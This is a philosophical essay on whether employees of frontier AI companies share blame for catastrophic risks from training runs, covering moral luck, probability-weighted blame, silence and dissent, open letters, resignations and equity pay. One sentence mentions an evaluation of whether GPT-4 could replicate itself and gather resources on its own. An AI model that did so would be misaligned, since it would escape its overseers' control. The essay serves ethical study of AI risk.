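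A causal account of complicity can apply even when no catastrophe has happened and there is no harm for anyone to have caused. People can help make a model dangerous before it does any harm, just as a builder can help make a house unsafe long before it falls down. Someone who holds a causal account can therefore say that the infrastructure engineer contributed to a danger that already exists.

If the catastrophe happens, an employee may have contributed to the risk without contributing to the deaths. Suppose one engineer prepared chemistry papers for the model's training and another prepared French novels, and the model later helped someone make a nerve agent. If the novels made no difference to how well the model understood chemistry, the second engineer might not have contributed to the deaths, but she still helped make a model that nobody could be confident was safe. On a causal account,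 she would be complicit in imposing the risk but not in the killings. On Kutz's account, she could be accountable for both, because she did her part in the whole project.

### The lucky and the unlucky engineer

The two infrastructure engineers did the same things with the same knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) sets out the principle that we shouldn't judge two people differently if they differ only in ways that neither controlled. If this principle is right, neither engineer is more to blame than the other.

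In *Moral Luck*, Nagel (1979) shows how far our ordinary judgements depart from this. He imagines someone who carelessly left the bath running with a baby in it. As she runs upstairs, she knows that if the baby has drowned she has done something awful, and that otherwise she has merely been careless. He suggests that blame in such cases seems to correspond to the person's fault multiplied by the seriousness of the outcome. Taken literally, that would mean an engineer whose work happens to cause no harm is not to blame. But Nagel also says that a drunk driver who mounts the pavement and hits nobody is still guilty of something, so the formula can't be quite right. He thinks the conflict between luck and control has no satisfactory solution.

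The executives of the lucky company might hope that a good outcome has justified their gamble. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* describes Bernard Williams's version of the painter Gauguin, who abandons his family to paint without knowing whether he will be any good. Williams thought only success could justify the choice, but he was writing about whether it was rational, and Gauguin's family could still complain even if he painted masterpieces. Nagel accepts that success can sometimes justify a revolution, but he thinks some acts are so risky that no result could make them right. Taking an unjustified 2% risk of killing half of humanity seems to be one of them.

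The philosopher Michael Zimmerman offers a way to keep some of these intuitions without blaming people for their luck. He holds that luck can change what a person is responsible for, but not how blameworthy she is. Rik Peels's *A Modal Solution to the Problem of Moral Luck* gives an example. Two men shoot at a target, knowing that two girls are playing nearby. One girl comes out of the bushes and one man's bullet kills her. Only he is to blame for killing her, but both men are equally blameworthy because they took the same risk.

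This suits complicity, because when we call someone complicit we are mainly saying what she has to answer for. Both engineers are complicit in imposing the risk, and the unlucky one is also complicit in the deaths if her work contributed to them. So the conditional view is right about the deaths, but they are not the only thing an employee could be complicit in.

What does the extra responsibility amount to if it adds no blame? Rolffs (2023), in *Resultant moral luck and the scope of moral responsibility*, proposes two kinds of responsibility, one for a person's acts of will and one for her actions and their results. Both come in degrees, but only the second depends on luck. The two engineers would be equally responsible in the first sense and very unequally in the second, which might explain why only the unlucky one owes bereaved families an apology. The philosopher Andrew Khoury concludes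 instead that people are responsible only for what goes on in their minds. Rolffs objects that an assassin would then not be responsible for killing her victim, or even for moving her finger.

Even if the engineers are equally blameworthy, we still have to decide how much blame they deserve for knowingly taking part in a 2% risk of catastrophe. An employee at the unlucky company might use Zimmerman's view to argue that she did nothing worse than the people at the lucky one, whom everybody has forgiven, but perhaps everybody was wrong to forgive them.

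### If nobody is left to blame anyone

If the unlucky company's model kills everyone, no court can try the engineer, no victim's family can hate her, and she won't be there to feel guilty. She can still deserve blame, because that doesn't depend on anyone being alive to blame her. Nagel points out that when a verdict depends on the outcome, people can say in advance what it would be for a given outcome. We can therefore say now that if the model kills everyone, those who knowingly helped to build it will have shared in killing them.

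But blame also has practical purposes. It can make people regret what they did, put things right or act differently next time, and it can do none of this after an extinction. Blame can influence how a company treats this danger only if it comes beforehand and is for the risk. On the conditional view, employees would be complicit only if the model caused a catastrophe, and by then nobody would be left to hold them to account.

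People can look back on a gamble with extinction only if humanity survived it, so judging such decisions only by their results would clear everyone we could ever judge. Häggström notes that the physicists who thought the first nuclear test very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere still ended their report by calling further work highly desirable. The test went ahead in 1945 anyway. We now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but the people in charge didn't know it then, so they can't use it in their defence. Häggström finds similar wording in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. OpenAI concluded that the model probably could not yet replicate itself and gather resources on its own, and called for further research into the risks, but released the model.

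### Is a 2% risk 2% as bad?

Sharing in a 2% risk of a death might seem 2% as bad as sharing in the death. Vallentyne (2010) defends a related idea in *Brute Luck and Responsibility*, that a person is responsible for an outcome to the extent that her choice made it more likely, so someone who punctures a sound tyre is more responsible for the flat than someone who punctures a tyre that was about to fail anyway. Bazargan-Forward likewise suggests that paying someone to tell a lie may be a little less wrong than telling it, because the payment is less certain to result in a lie.

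Vallentyne is writing about outcomes that actually happen, and discounting blame in proportion to probability works badly for risks. Suppose the woman who plays Russian roulette has a revolver with fifty chambers and one bullet. Her housemate faces a 2% risk of death, but the woman surely deserves more than a fiftieth of a murderer's blame, because she was willing to risk a life for fun. A driver who imposes the same risk on a pedestrian because it is the only way to get a dying child to hospital may deserve no blame at all. Blame for a risk depends on the person's reasons for taking it as well as on its size.

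Discounting blame by the probability of harm goes wrong with trivial risks. If a careful motorist has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone on each trip, discounting gives her a billionth of a killer's blame, when she deserves none. Multiplying by the number of lives at stake makes the mistake much worse. Häggström thinks that even crossing the street has some chance of starting a global catastrophe, and he cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that 10,000 trillion people could live on Earth in the future. If crossing the street had one chance in 1,000 trillion of preventing all those lives, the expected loss would be ten lives, and an ordinary pedestrian would get more blame than someone who murdered one person.

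Discounting blame by probability can mislead in either direction when the risk is enormous. An employee might find it reassuring that her company's gamble is only 2% as bad as killing everyone, but a 2% chance of killing everyone still amounts to 160 million expected deaths. Nor is the gamble obviously equivalent to killing 160 million people for certain. Someone who helps with a certain massacre accepts that people will die, while an AI employee can sincerely hope that nobody will. On the other hand, humanity could rebuild after losing 160 million people, but not after everyone is dead.

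Häggström is cautious about such calculations for the same reason. He calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He thinks this should count very heavily against releasing a model, but he won't say it settles the matter, because philosophers and decision theorists still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by vast losses.

Taking a risk seems to deserve no blame when there is good enough reason to take it. Once the risk is too high to justify, blame should rise quickly with the probability of harm and level off well before the harm is certain. Someone who fires at a person with an 80% chance of killing him is about as much to blame as someone whose shot is certain to kill. This doesn't tell us exactly how much blame a 2% risk deserves, but an employee who knowingly helps to take an unjustified risk with everyone's lives can't expect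 the low probability to excuse most of it.

### Leaving after the third of ten models

Companies train more than one model. If a company trains ten, each with an independent 2% risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. An employee who leaves after the third model has taken part in runs with a combined risk of about 5.9%.

Suppose the seventh model causes the catastrophe and nothing she did contributed to it. On the conditional view, she is complicit in nothing, while a colleague who joined just in time for the seventh run is complicit in all the deaths, even though she took part in almost three times as much risk as he did. The risk view handles this better. Only he has to answer for the deaths, but if their roles and reasons were the same, she is at least as much to blame.

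Whether she is also complicit in the later runs depends on the plan she joined and whether the company still uses her work. On Kutz's account, she could be held responsible for the whole series because she did her part in a plan for ten models. That seems too harsh if she had no part in the last seven. But if the company still uses her code when it trains the seventh model, she is contributing to that run too, even though she has left.

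The 18% figure is correct only if the risks are independent, and they might have a common cause. If there is a 2% chance that the company's training method is fatally flawed, and any flaw would cause a catastrophe with the first model, the total risk from all ten is only 2%. If a flaw becomes dangerous only when models are very capable, we can learn little about the fourth model from three harmless ones. An employee who leaves after the third may then have avoided contributing to most of the risk, even though she worked on three of the ten models.

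She might defend each run separately by saying it adds only two percentage points. Someone who reasons like this could approve all ten, although she would never have agreed to an 18% risk if the company had proposed it at the start. If the risks are independent and she expects to stay for all ten models, she should consider the combined 18% risk before she takes the job.

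## Condoning, silence and open dissent

An employee's attitude to her company's gamble can connect her to it, as her work can. She might defend the gamble to her friends, say nothing about it, or criticise it in public while continuing to work there.

### Approval that changes nothing

To condone a wrong is to treat it as acceptable, by approving of it, forgiving it or letting it pass. Suppose an engineer retired from the fictional company before it began work on the dangerous model. He reads the 2% estimate and tells his sister that the risk is worth taking. He never mentions it again, and nobody acts differently because of what he said.

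Mellema would count the retired engineer's approval as complicity, but Lepora and Goodin would call him a bystander. Mellema's view has some appeal, because the engineer has taken the company's side against the people it endangers. If the farmer in Malawi overheard him, she could fairly resent how little he thinks of her life, but that is a different complaint from saying he helped to endanger it. If approval were enough, every newspaper reader who learned of the training run and shrugged would be complicit in it too.

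It seems better to treat condoning without effect as a separate fault from complicity. We can then blame the retired engineer for his attitude without claiming that he shares in what the company did. One could instead limit the charge of complicity to insiders who condone, since a citizen who cheers her own country's unjust war seems more deeply involved than a foreigner who cheers it. But the citizen also helps pay for the war and can vote against it, and without those links it is much less clear that cheering makes her complicit.

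Condoning is more likely to have an effect at an AI company than in the usual examples. A man who forgives his brother's only robbery can't contribute to it, because it is over. AI companies train one model after another, so anyone who excuses one training run probably does so while colleagues are preparing the next. Approval can also help a company without being used, as when a respected scientist agrees that the company may quote her if there is a scandal, and none occurs.

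### When silence reassures people

Swimmers who see a lifeguard sitting quietly assume that the water is safe, because they expect her to notice a dangerous current and warn them. They conclude nothing from a dozing tourist. Silence reassures people only if they think the silent person would know about a danger and mention it, and it contributes to a wrong only if somebody then relies on that reassurance.

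The evaluator is like the lifeguard. Suppose the executives release each model unless an evaluator objects within two days. If she has doubts but doesn't object in that time, her silence has the same effect as signing an approval. Her failure to object also passes the NESS test, since the executives' decision was sufficient for a release only in combination with that failure. An employee with no role in releases, such as the person who waters the office plants, could say nothing for years without reassuring anyone.

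Colleagues can mislead one another in the same way. Suppose seven engineers on a team privately think the run should wait. One would say so if a single colleague had already spoken, another if two had, and so on, up to one who would wait for six. The seventh is willing to speak first but doesn't want to annoy her manager. If she speaks, the other six follow one by one. If she keeps quiet, all seven see that everyone else looks calm and conclude that they are alone in their doubts. But if the engineer who needed one colleague to speak first had needed two, no one would have followed the seventh. She can't see how many colleagues each of the others is waiting for, so she can't tell how much her silence contributes.

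Something like this may happen at real companies. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a repost from Axios, described widespread concern among employees at Anthropic and OpenAI that it may not be safe to release their newest models or to train more capable ones. "Widespread" is vague, but an outsider who only saw these employees going to work every day would not know they were worried.

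### More than a thousand signatures

In July 2026, employees of several frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It warned that AI might advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and more than 1,200 by the next (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

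John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, another AI company, signed the statement because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Common knowledge, which the seven engineers lacked, means that people know something, know that the others know it, and so on.

But signing isn't much of a protest against one's own employer. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that the signatories didn't ask for a stop or a pause, and that they included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist. An engineer can't distance herself from the executives by signing a statement they also signed. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that both OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea. One signatory from Google even thought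 that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a planned response to a panicked one.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger thezvi credits the careful wording for the number of signatures. The drafters asked for preparation rather than immediate action, avoided the word "pause" and didn't spell out the threat to human survival, so people with very different views could sign. As a result, readers can infer little about what a particular signatory believes, and even less about what someone who didn't sign believes. If all 1,200 signatories had worked at Anthropic or OpenAI, they would have made up only about an eighth of the two companies' staff. The others may have found the statement too strong or too weak, or may never have seen it.

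### Lending the company a good name

Some employees reassure the public simply by taking the job. Outsiders can't inspect a frontier company's safety work, so they look at who is willing to work there. If a researcher known for worrying about extinction joins, they assume she has looked closely and concluded that the company acts responsibly. The company then gains the advantages Ellen described, whether or not it deserves the trust. According to this endorsement argument, the fictional safety researcher may contribute to the training run just by being on the staff, however good her research is.

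How misleading an employee's presence is depends on why people think she joined. Suppose a lawmaker thinks there is a 50% chance that a company is responsible. He also thinks there is an 80% chance she would join a responsible company and a 20% chance she would join an irresponsible one. When he hears that she has joined it, he should raise his estimate to 80%. But suppose there is actually a 70% chance she would join an irresponsible company, to make it safer. Then the news should raise his estimate only to about 53%, and the rest of the increase is unearned trust that comes from his mistake about her reasons.

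The YouTuber Liron Shapira makes a similar charge against Anthropic as a whole. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025), he accepts that its employees are sincerely worried but argues that "if they're building AI, that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". On this view, their sincerity makes the problem worse, because a company that had never seemed to care would do little to convince others that building AI is acceptable. Rob Miles, debating him, thought Anthropic was well placed to work on safety but should approach government differently, because it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence.

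### Can an employee cancel the signal?

When Carlsmith joined Anthropic, he worried that people like him would seem to endorse a company more than they did, and would lead others to trust it too much. He published his disagreements partly to prevent this. He didn't endorse everything Anthropic had done, was more worried about misaligned AI than he thought most people there were, and suspected that he would push harder for regulation. He also wrote that a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any company, including Anthropic, to try to build superintelligence yet. But he didn't disclaim all endorsement, because he did feel better about working for Anthropic than for some of its competitors.

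A statement like this can correct the lawmaker's mistake if he reads it, but many people who know where Carlsmith works will never read a long essay about why he went there. Even a short text can reach the public distorted. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* asked for the tools to slow down if necessary, but the headline on Gold's story described them as calling for a slowdown.

Open disagreement may also make the company look better, because people may think that a company must be unusually honest if its employees can say publicly that its technology might end humanity. The company also usually keeps some control over what its employees say. Before he started at Anthropic, Carlsmith arranged that he could write freely about AI as long as he made clear that he was speaking only for himself, and he said that he would have a strong reason to leave if he could no longer write as he wished.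 But he needs approval to write about his own work at the company. This rule is ordinary, but it covers the subject on which outsiders most need an insider's opinion.

An employee who dissents openly can cancel her endorsement for people who read her statement and believe it, and to that extent she contributes less to the wrong. Her dissent doesn't reduce the rest of her contribution, because her work has the same effect on the training run whatever anyone thinks of her reasons for working there.

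Other employees have come under pressure to make similar statements. In an online debate in 2025, critics argued that safety researchers who would prefer an international ban on superintelligence should say so publicly. Otherwise, they said, lawmakers who look to the companies for signs of danger would think the researchers had everything under control. The critics also suspected that people who had joined for the money could pass as silent idealists.

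A safety researcher at Google DeepMind replied that hardly anyone would notice such statements, and that senior managers who did might dismiss safety staff as troublemakers. He preferred to argue inside the company. He also pointed out that some of the silent researchers don't want a ban. He thought the public should assume that anyone speaking for a large company is holding something back, but he conceded that people who had watched a recent interview with him might draw the wrong conclusions from it. That concession means that silence falsely reassures at least some people, even if his influence inside the company justifies it.

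### The dissenter who stays

An Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable went much further than the signatories later did. In the same debate, the employee called the world's approach to AI extremely reckless and thought a decades-long global moratorium would be an improvement. The employee stayed because they believed it was good for Anthropic in particular to have more influence, but would probably have quit if many people at rival companies had felt the same way.

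This needn't be hypocritical, though critics may call it that. A Newfoundland trawlerman could have campaigned for a limit on everyone's catch while continuing to fish, since stopping on his own wouldn't have saved the cod. His campaign would show that he wanted the fishing to stop and that he knew what it was doing to the cod.

The same goes for an engineer who publicly calls the fictional training run wrong and keeps working on it. She shares less of the company's purpose than most of her colleagues, but she can't claim she didn't understand what she was helping with. A colleague who does the same work might sincerely believe the argument about careless rivals. Suppose the badness of the run is 1 and each contributes 0.5. The dissenter has a responsibility of 1 and a shared purpose of 0. The believer has a responsibility of 0.5, because his mistake partly excuses him, and a shared purpose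 of 0.8. On Lepora and Goodin's formula, the dissenter scores 0.5 and the believer 0.65. If shared purpose instead increases the blame for what each contributes, she still scores 0.5 but he scores only 0.45. These invented numbers show that a dissenter can be more or less to blame than a believer, depending on how much her attitude matters.

A colleague who privately agrees with the dissenter and says nothing is in a morally worse position than she is. He does the same work with the same knowledge, and he also reassures anyone who takes his silence for approval. She already knew the run was wrong before her public statement proved it. Blaming her more than him because she left evidence of that knowledge would be perverse, and it would teach employees to hide their doubts.

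An employee can also stop reassuring people without claiming to know that anything is wrong. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reported that Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, had written that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, and wasn't sure. His post appeared hours before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a much stronger warning. Clark admitted much less than a dissenter would, but people can no longer take his silence to mean that he has no worries.

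### Two letters from people who left

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team until February 2026, told his colleagues in *Why I Left Anthropic* that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, both "within myself" and within the organisation. He didn't say which of his own actions he meant. Landymore called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics" in *Doom and Gloom*. Sharma had given more detail in two internal documents, but confidentiality agreements stopped him from sharing them. He had meant only to say goodbye and hadn't expected so many people to read the letter. He then began a planned period of silence.

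Readers of the letter learned that someone responsible for safeguards had left believing that the world was in peril, and not only from AI. But he praised his colleagues' integrity and was proud of the defences he had developed against AI-assisted bioterrorism. A reader could reasonably come away trusting Anthropic either more or less. He never said that his work had contributed to a wrong, so the letter was not a confession of complicity.

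Shaya Zarkesh was more specific about his own part. He joined Anthropic in October 2024 to research training models to use computers and later led an internal research infrastructure team, so his job was fairly close to the fictional infrastructure engineer's. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, written about three months after he quit, Zarkesh (2026) said it had been deeply unsettling to consider that work he was proud of might have made the world worse. He thought Anthropic had significantly accelerated the AI race, though he gave it a great deal of credit for costly decisions such as delaying its next large training run.

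He didn't realize how motivated his own reasoning had been until he left. He argued that Anthropic justifies pushing ahead largely by its distrust of other developers, which gives its staff a reason to keep distrusting them. If staff thought better of those developers, they would find it harder to defend their own work.

If Zarkesh is right, many silent employees aren't hiding doubts. They reassure the public sincerely, but their reassurance is weaker evidence than it seems because they have a motive not to look for problems. People who leave have motives too, since it is more comfortable to think that a job you gave up was harmful than that you were wrong to leave it.

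Zarkesh dedicated the letter to his former colleagues. Someone who reads it and stays at Anthropic may have good reasons to disagree with him. But because he has spoken openly about his own part, she can no longer say it never occurred to her that her work might be doing harm.

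## Equity and benefiting from the risk

Someone who reads Zarkesh's letter and stays at Anthropic may also have a lot of money at stake in that decision. AI companies pay their staff partly in equity (shares or rights to shares), which gains value when the company does well. An employee who thinks her company is risking other people's lives may therefore stand to gain financially from that risk.

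### How the shares work

Companies usually grant equity as options or restricted stock units. An option lets an employee buy a share later at a price set when she receives the option. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reported from Anthropic's filing that this price averaged $2.89 for the company's outstanding options. Anyone who bought a share at that price and sold it at the November 2026 listing price of $83 would gain about $80 before tax. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give the employee a share without her paying for it.

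An employee owns her equity only once it vests, often in stages over several years, which gives her a reason to stay. Anthropic's outstanding options were worth about $98 billion in June 2026, after subtracting the cost of exercising them, and about half of that had vested. The filing doesn't show how this wealth is divided among individuals, and any particular engineer's share could be far from the average.

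Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so some companies arrange tender offers, in which a buyer offers staff and other shareholders a set price for their shares. Anthropic completed one in April 2026, for about $4.66 billion. The sellers got roughly $26 a share, less than a third of the listing price seven months later.

Anthropic is now a public company. It closed its offering on 20 November, having sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The price was $87.64 after three days of trading, but most holders can't yet sell freely (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). IBTimes UK reported that eligible staff could transfer up to 10% of their holdings on the first day and another 35% after the annual results. Restrictions on the rest may last until mid-May 2027. The seven founders face restrictions of up to a year, but they sold more than 23 million shares in the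 offering for over $1.9 billion.

OpenAI was still private in late November 2026. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reported that OpenAI might list as early as 2027 and was seeking new investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Until it lists, its staff can sell their shares only privately.

Anthropic also matches the shares its employees pledge to charity. About half of employees take part in the programme, according to Canelakes. The company gives three shares for each one pledged by a longer-serving employee, and one for each pledged by a newer employee. Canelakes cites an estimate that staff have pledged about $23 billion in shares, to which the company would add roughly $53 billion.

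An employee's equity could matter morally in four ways. It lets her benefit from the company's conduct, gives her an incentive to continue that conduct, makes her a part-owner, and may bias her judgement. Only ownership can make her complicit by itself, and only when it gives her control over the company or supplies it with money. The other three can affect what she owes or how much blame she deserves.

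### Benefiting without contributing

Benefiting from a wrong is not enough to make someone blameworthy. An undertaker who earns a fee from a murder victim's funeral is better off because of the murder, but nobody would call him complicit in it or blame him for taking the fee. The same is true of a locksmith who gets more work after a burglary.

Thomas Pogge argued that people in rich countries wrong the global poor partly by profiting from unjust international rules. In response, the philosopher Norbert Anwander accepts that people who contribute to an injustice have duties to its victims, but he doubts that benefiting from it creates such duties by itself.

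At AI companies, an employee's equity can easily be out of proportion to their contribution to the models. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) predicted that the wealth from the listing would reach everyone from early researchers to administrative staff. An office manager who joined in 2022 could easily own far more stock than an infrastructure engineer who joined in September 2026 and has no vested shares, even though the engineer does much more to produce the next model.

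Daniel Butt thinks that people who innocently benefit from a wrong can owe something to its victims. He argues that anyone who sincerely condemns an injustice should want its effects undone, and that it is inconsistent to make an exception for the effects that benefit them. If a thief takes your neighbour's bicycle and leaves it in your garage, you have done nothing wrong, but it would be inconsistent to condemn the theft and still use the bicycle.

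The example is persuasive partly because the bicycle still belongs to your neighbour. Robert Goodin and Christian Barry, who also write about people who merely benefit from a wrong, note that such cases are fairly simple when the beneficiary can return the gain to its rightful owner. An engineer can't return her shares to the farmer in Malawi, because they never belonged to the farmer.

Even if Butt is right, he has shown only that beneficiaries have a duty. If you refuse to return the stolen bicycle, you are to blame for keeping it, but that doesn't make you an accomplice in the theft. Likewise, an employee might do wrong by keeping money she ought to give up without becoming more complicit in the training run that produced it.

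The employees applied for jobs that came with equity, and many probably negotiated for more. Avia Pasternak argues that people who benefit from wrongdoing voluntarily have stronger duties to its victims than people who couldn't avoid benefiting. This fits the employees better than Butt's account, which concerns people who benefit involuntarily. But an undertaker also chooses to profit from a death, so benefiting voluntarily can't always be enough for blame.

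Barry and David Wiens offer another explanation. They hold that innocent beneficiaries have special duties to the victims if and only if receiving and keeping the benefit sustains the wrongful harm. If you keep the bicycle, your neighbour stays without one, whereas the undertaker's fee doesn't prolong anything the murderer did. This explanation handles both cases well, but it appeals to contribution, since on their view people who sustain a harm have these duties because they contribute to it.

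Accepting shares can help the company impose the risk, because a company that pays partly in shares has more cash left for chips. A start-up might be unable to train a model without that cash. It probably matters very little to Anthropic now, which had $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

Shares also help companies attract and keep employees. But an engineer who joins for the shares contributes through her engineering, which we have already counted, so treating her shares as a second contribution would count her engineering twice.

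### A gain now and perhaps a harm later

Philosophers who write about benefiting from injustice usually have in mind people who hold the proceeds of past wrongs, such as slavery or colonial conquest. With a dangerous training run, the benefit may come before the harm. An employee could sell her shares in 2027 and spend the money years before the model harmed anyone, if it ever did.

If the wrong is imposing the risk, an employee with equity may already have benefited from it, because the company has already imposed the risk and investors are paying for the profits they expect from doing so.

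It is harder to see who loses what the staff gain, because the engineer's money comes from investors who want to buy her shares, not from the farmer. But some of the shareholders' gain does seem to come at other people's expense, whatever compensation the company may owe them. A factory that dumps its waste in a river makes part of its profit by not paying for treatment, and the fictional company similarly pays nothing for the risk it imposes. If it had to give each of eight billion people just $1,000 to accept a 1% chance of death, it would owe $8 trillion, more than five times the $1.5 trillion at which Anthropic listed, and many people would refuse that amount.

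Employees can also say that they hope everyone will gain. Unlike a bank robber, who wants the bank's money for himself, most AI researchers would be delighted if the farmer's children never caught malaria. The engineer also faces the same 1% chance of death as the farmer, so it is unfair to portray her as simply profiting from other people's misfortune.

Sharing the risk doesn't put the engineer in the same position as the other woman, because only the engineer chose to take part, and only she will be rich if the run goes well. Risking her own life is also a weak defence for endangering others, as it is for a drunk driver.

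### Paid to take the risk

Equity can give employees a financial reason to accept a risk of catastrophe, even though a catastrophe would make their shares worthless. Suppose the infrastructure engineer owns $10 million in shares, which a successful run would make 10% more valuable and a catastrophe would wipe out. With a 2% risk, her shares would be worth 0.98 × $11 million on average, or $10.78 million. The run raises the expected value of her shares as long as the risk stays below about 9%.

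A shareholder can't lose more than she invested, however many people a catastrophe kills. thezvi observes that, for someone choosing between Anthropic's shares and its bonds, the two would perform identically if the company killed everyone. A shareholder has strong reasons to avoid a catastrophe, but she had them before she owned any shares.

An incentive helps explain why someone contributes. If the engineer would have done the same work for a salary, the shares haven't made her any more complicit. If she wanted to leave in June but stayed until November because more shares were about to vest, the shares explain five extra months of work. She is complicit in what that work helped to do, and staying for this reason reflects worse on her than staying because she believed the run would save lives. An employee who needed the money for her mother's medical treatment would have a better excuse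 for the same five months.

Executives who design the pay scheme bear more responsibility than the employees who receive shares under it. Giving shares to 3,000 people gives all of them a financial reason to want the next release to go ahead, including those who are supposed to object if it looks dangerous.

### Owning part of the company

Bazargan-Forward's view that authority links people to wrongs was hard to apply to the infrastructure engineer, who never seems to have authorised the company to do anything. Her shares might provide that authorisation. Directors act partly on behalf of shareholders, and she accepted this arrangement when she accepted the shares. Perhaps she then bears some responsibility for what the directors foreseeably do in pursuit of profit.

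How far this applies depends on what the owners control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters. An employee with one in 100,000 of the remaining votes has about one vote in 200,000, and the founders could outvote her even if every other shareholder agreed with her. A separate trust chooses most of the directors. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also by law weigh shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people it affects. For these reasons, its directors are hardly her agents in the way that a hired assassin is his client's agent.

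Employees other than the founders get another class of share, which lets them vote on certain limited matters but gives them no claim on the company's profits. On thezvi's reading, an employee's votes depend almost entirely on how many shares she has pledged to charity, and the staff and founders together can overrule the trust. So an employee may gain influence over the company by giving away a fortune. If she uses that influence to remove a safeguard, she contributes to any resulting danger as a voter rather than as an engineer.

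Owners can also contribute by supplying money. An investor who buys new shares from the company helps pay for the next training run, but if the investor buys existing shares from an employee, the money goes to the employee. Employees who exercise options also pay the company, but only a small amount at $2.89 a share.

Ownership without control or money ties a person only very weakly to what a company does. Khaleej Times cites an estimate that funds tracking stock market indexes will buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of 2026. These funds hold the savings of ordinary people, many of whom don't know they own part of Anthropic. If ownership alone made people complicit, a retired bus driver whose pension is invested in one of these funds would be complicit too.

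### Should the people who judge the risk hold shares?

When Carlsmith announced he was joining Anthropic, a reader asked why he felt comfortable taking equity. The reader thought anyone helping to shape Claude's character should make sure they wouldn't lose huge sums by concluding that further training or deployment was unsafe. The reader also thought people with influence over risk assessment should ideally sell their other AI investments, though he recognized this would be difficult.

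Anthropic's shares fell by 8.5% on their second day of trading, so someone who held $10 million of them lost $850,000 on paper. An evaluator knows before she reports a serious danger that her report might cause a drop of that size.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He said it was worst for the company's leaders, who have the most shares and the most influence, and that refusing equity would remove much of it. But he wasn't willing to turn down so much money casually. Some of his reasons were altruistic, since he could donate it or pay for his own projects. Others were personal, such as security, helping his family and perhaps raising children, and he said he was giving weight to both.

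He also wondered what the general rule should be. If only safety staff gave up equity, they would earn far less than colleagues who make models more powerful, and good researchers who care about both safety and money might choose those jobs instead. Companies could avoid this by paying safety staff the same total in cash. For now, he planned to accept the shares and give them up later if his role or the situation changed.

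An Anthropic employee said in the discussion that his shares hardly affected his decisions. He couldn't remember ever thinking about them when he argued for something that would cost the company money, and he suspected that his friends, status and wish not to hurt people's feelings biased him much more. Another reader replied that people often don't notice what influences them. The employee conceded that outsiders had no particular reason to believe him.

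He may be right about himself. The worry, though, is that the evidence about AI risk is so unclear that an honest person can find respectable grounds for whichever conclusion suits her, without consciously thinking about the share price. We can therefore learn very little from an employee's sincerity about whether her shares have influenced her. His point about friends and status is a good reason to look out for those biases too, but it doesn't make the financial one harmless.

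Holding shares could also make a warning more believable, since the person giving it stands to lose money. One participant thought this might persuade colleagues, who would know they were all in the same position. Outsiders may instead find the warning less believable, because many already think companies talk about extinction to make their products sound impressive.

Bias alone doesn't make an evaluator complicit, because if she reports her results accurately, she hasn't helped anyone do wrong. Her bias matters most when she makes a mistake. A surgeon who drinks before an operation can't excuse an error by saying he was drunk. Similarly, an evaluator who accepted an avoidable conflict of interest has a weaker excuse if it makes her miss a danger. Bias therefore matters much less in employees whose jobs don't involve judging safety.

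The strongest part of Carlsmith's defence is his point about pay, which shows that the fault may lie with the scheme rather than with the people who accept it. That is a good reason for companies to pay evaluators in cash, but a weaker reason for a particular evaluator to keep her shares, especially if she could live very comfortably on her salary.

### Leaving before the shares vest

Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity when he resigned in September 2026. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. Nolan reported that he publicly warned on leaving that neither company was acting responsibly. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, Anthropic's staff have to stay for six months before their first shares vest, so he left two months too early to receive any.

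Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That is a good answer to the charge that his warning was marketing, but it doesn't show that the warning was correct. Coxon said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners.

He kept his equity in OpenAI, so he might benefit if a scandal at Anthropic helped OpenAI, its closest rival. But he criticised OpenAI too, saying that its staff hadn't deeply absorbed what was at stake for civilisation, and a public scare about the whole industry could presumably hurt OpenAI's shares as well.

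His case shows that benefit and contribution are separate. If both companies used his research in training runs that were wrong, he contributed to both, though he has shares only in OpenAI. It would be odd to say that he was complicit only in OpenAI's training. Giving up those shares tomorrow wouldn't make him less complicit in its past training either, because OpenAI would still have his research. The equity he gave up at Anthropic is better understood as fairly strong evidence of his motives, since most people would have been tempted to wait two more months.

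### Refusing the money or giving it away

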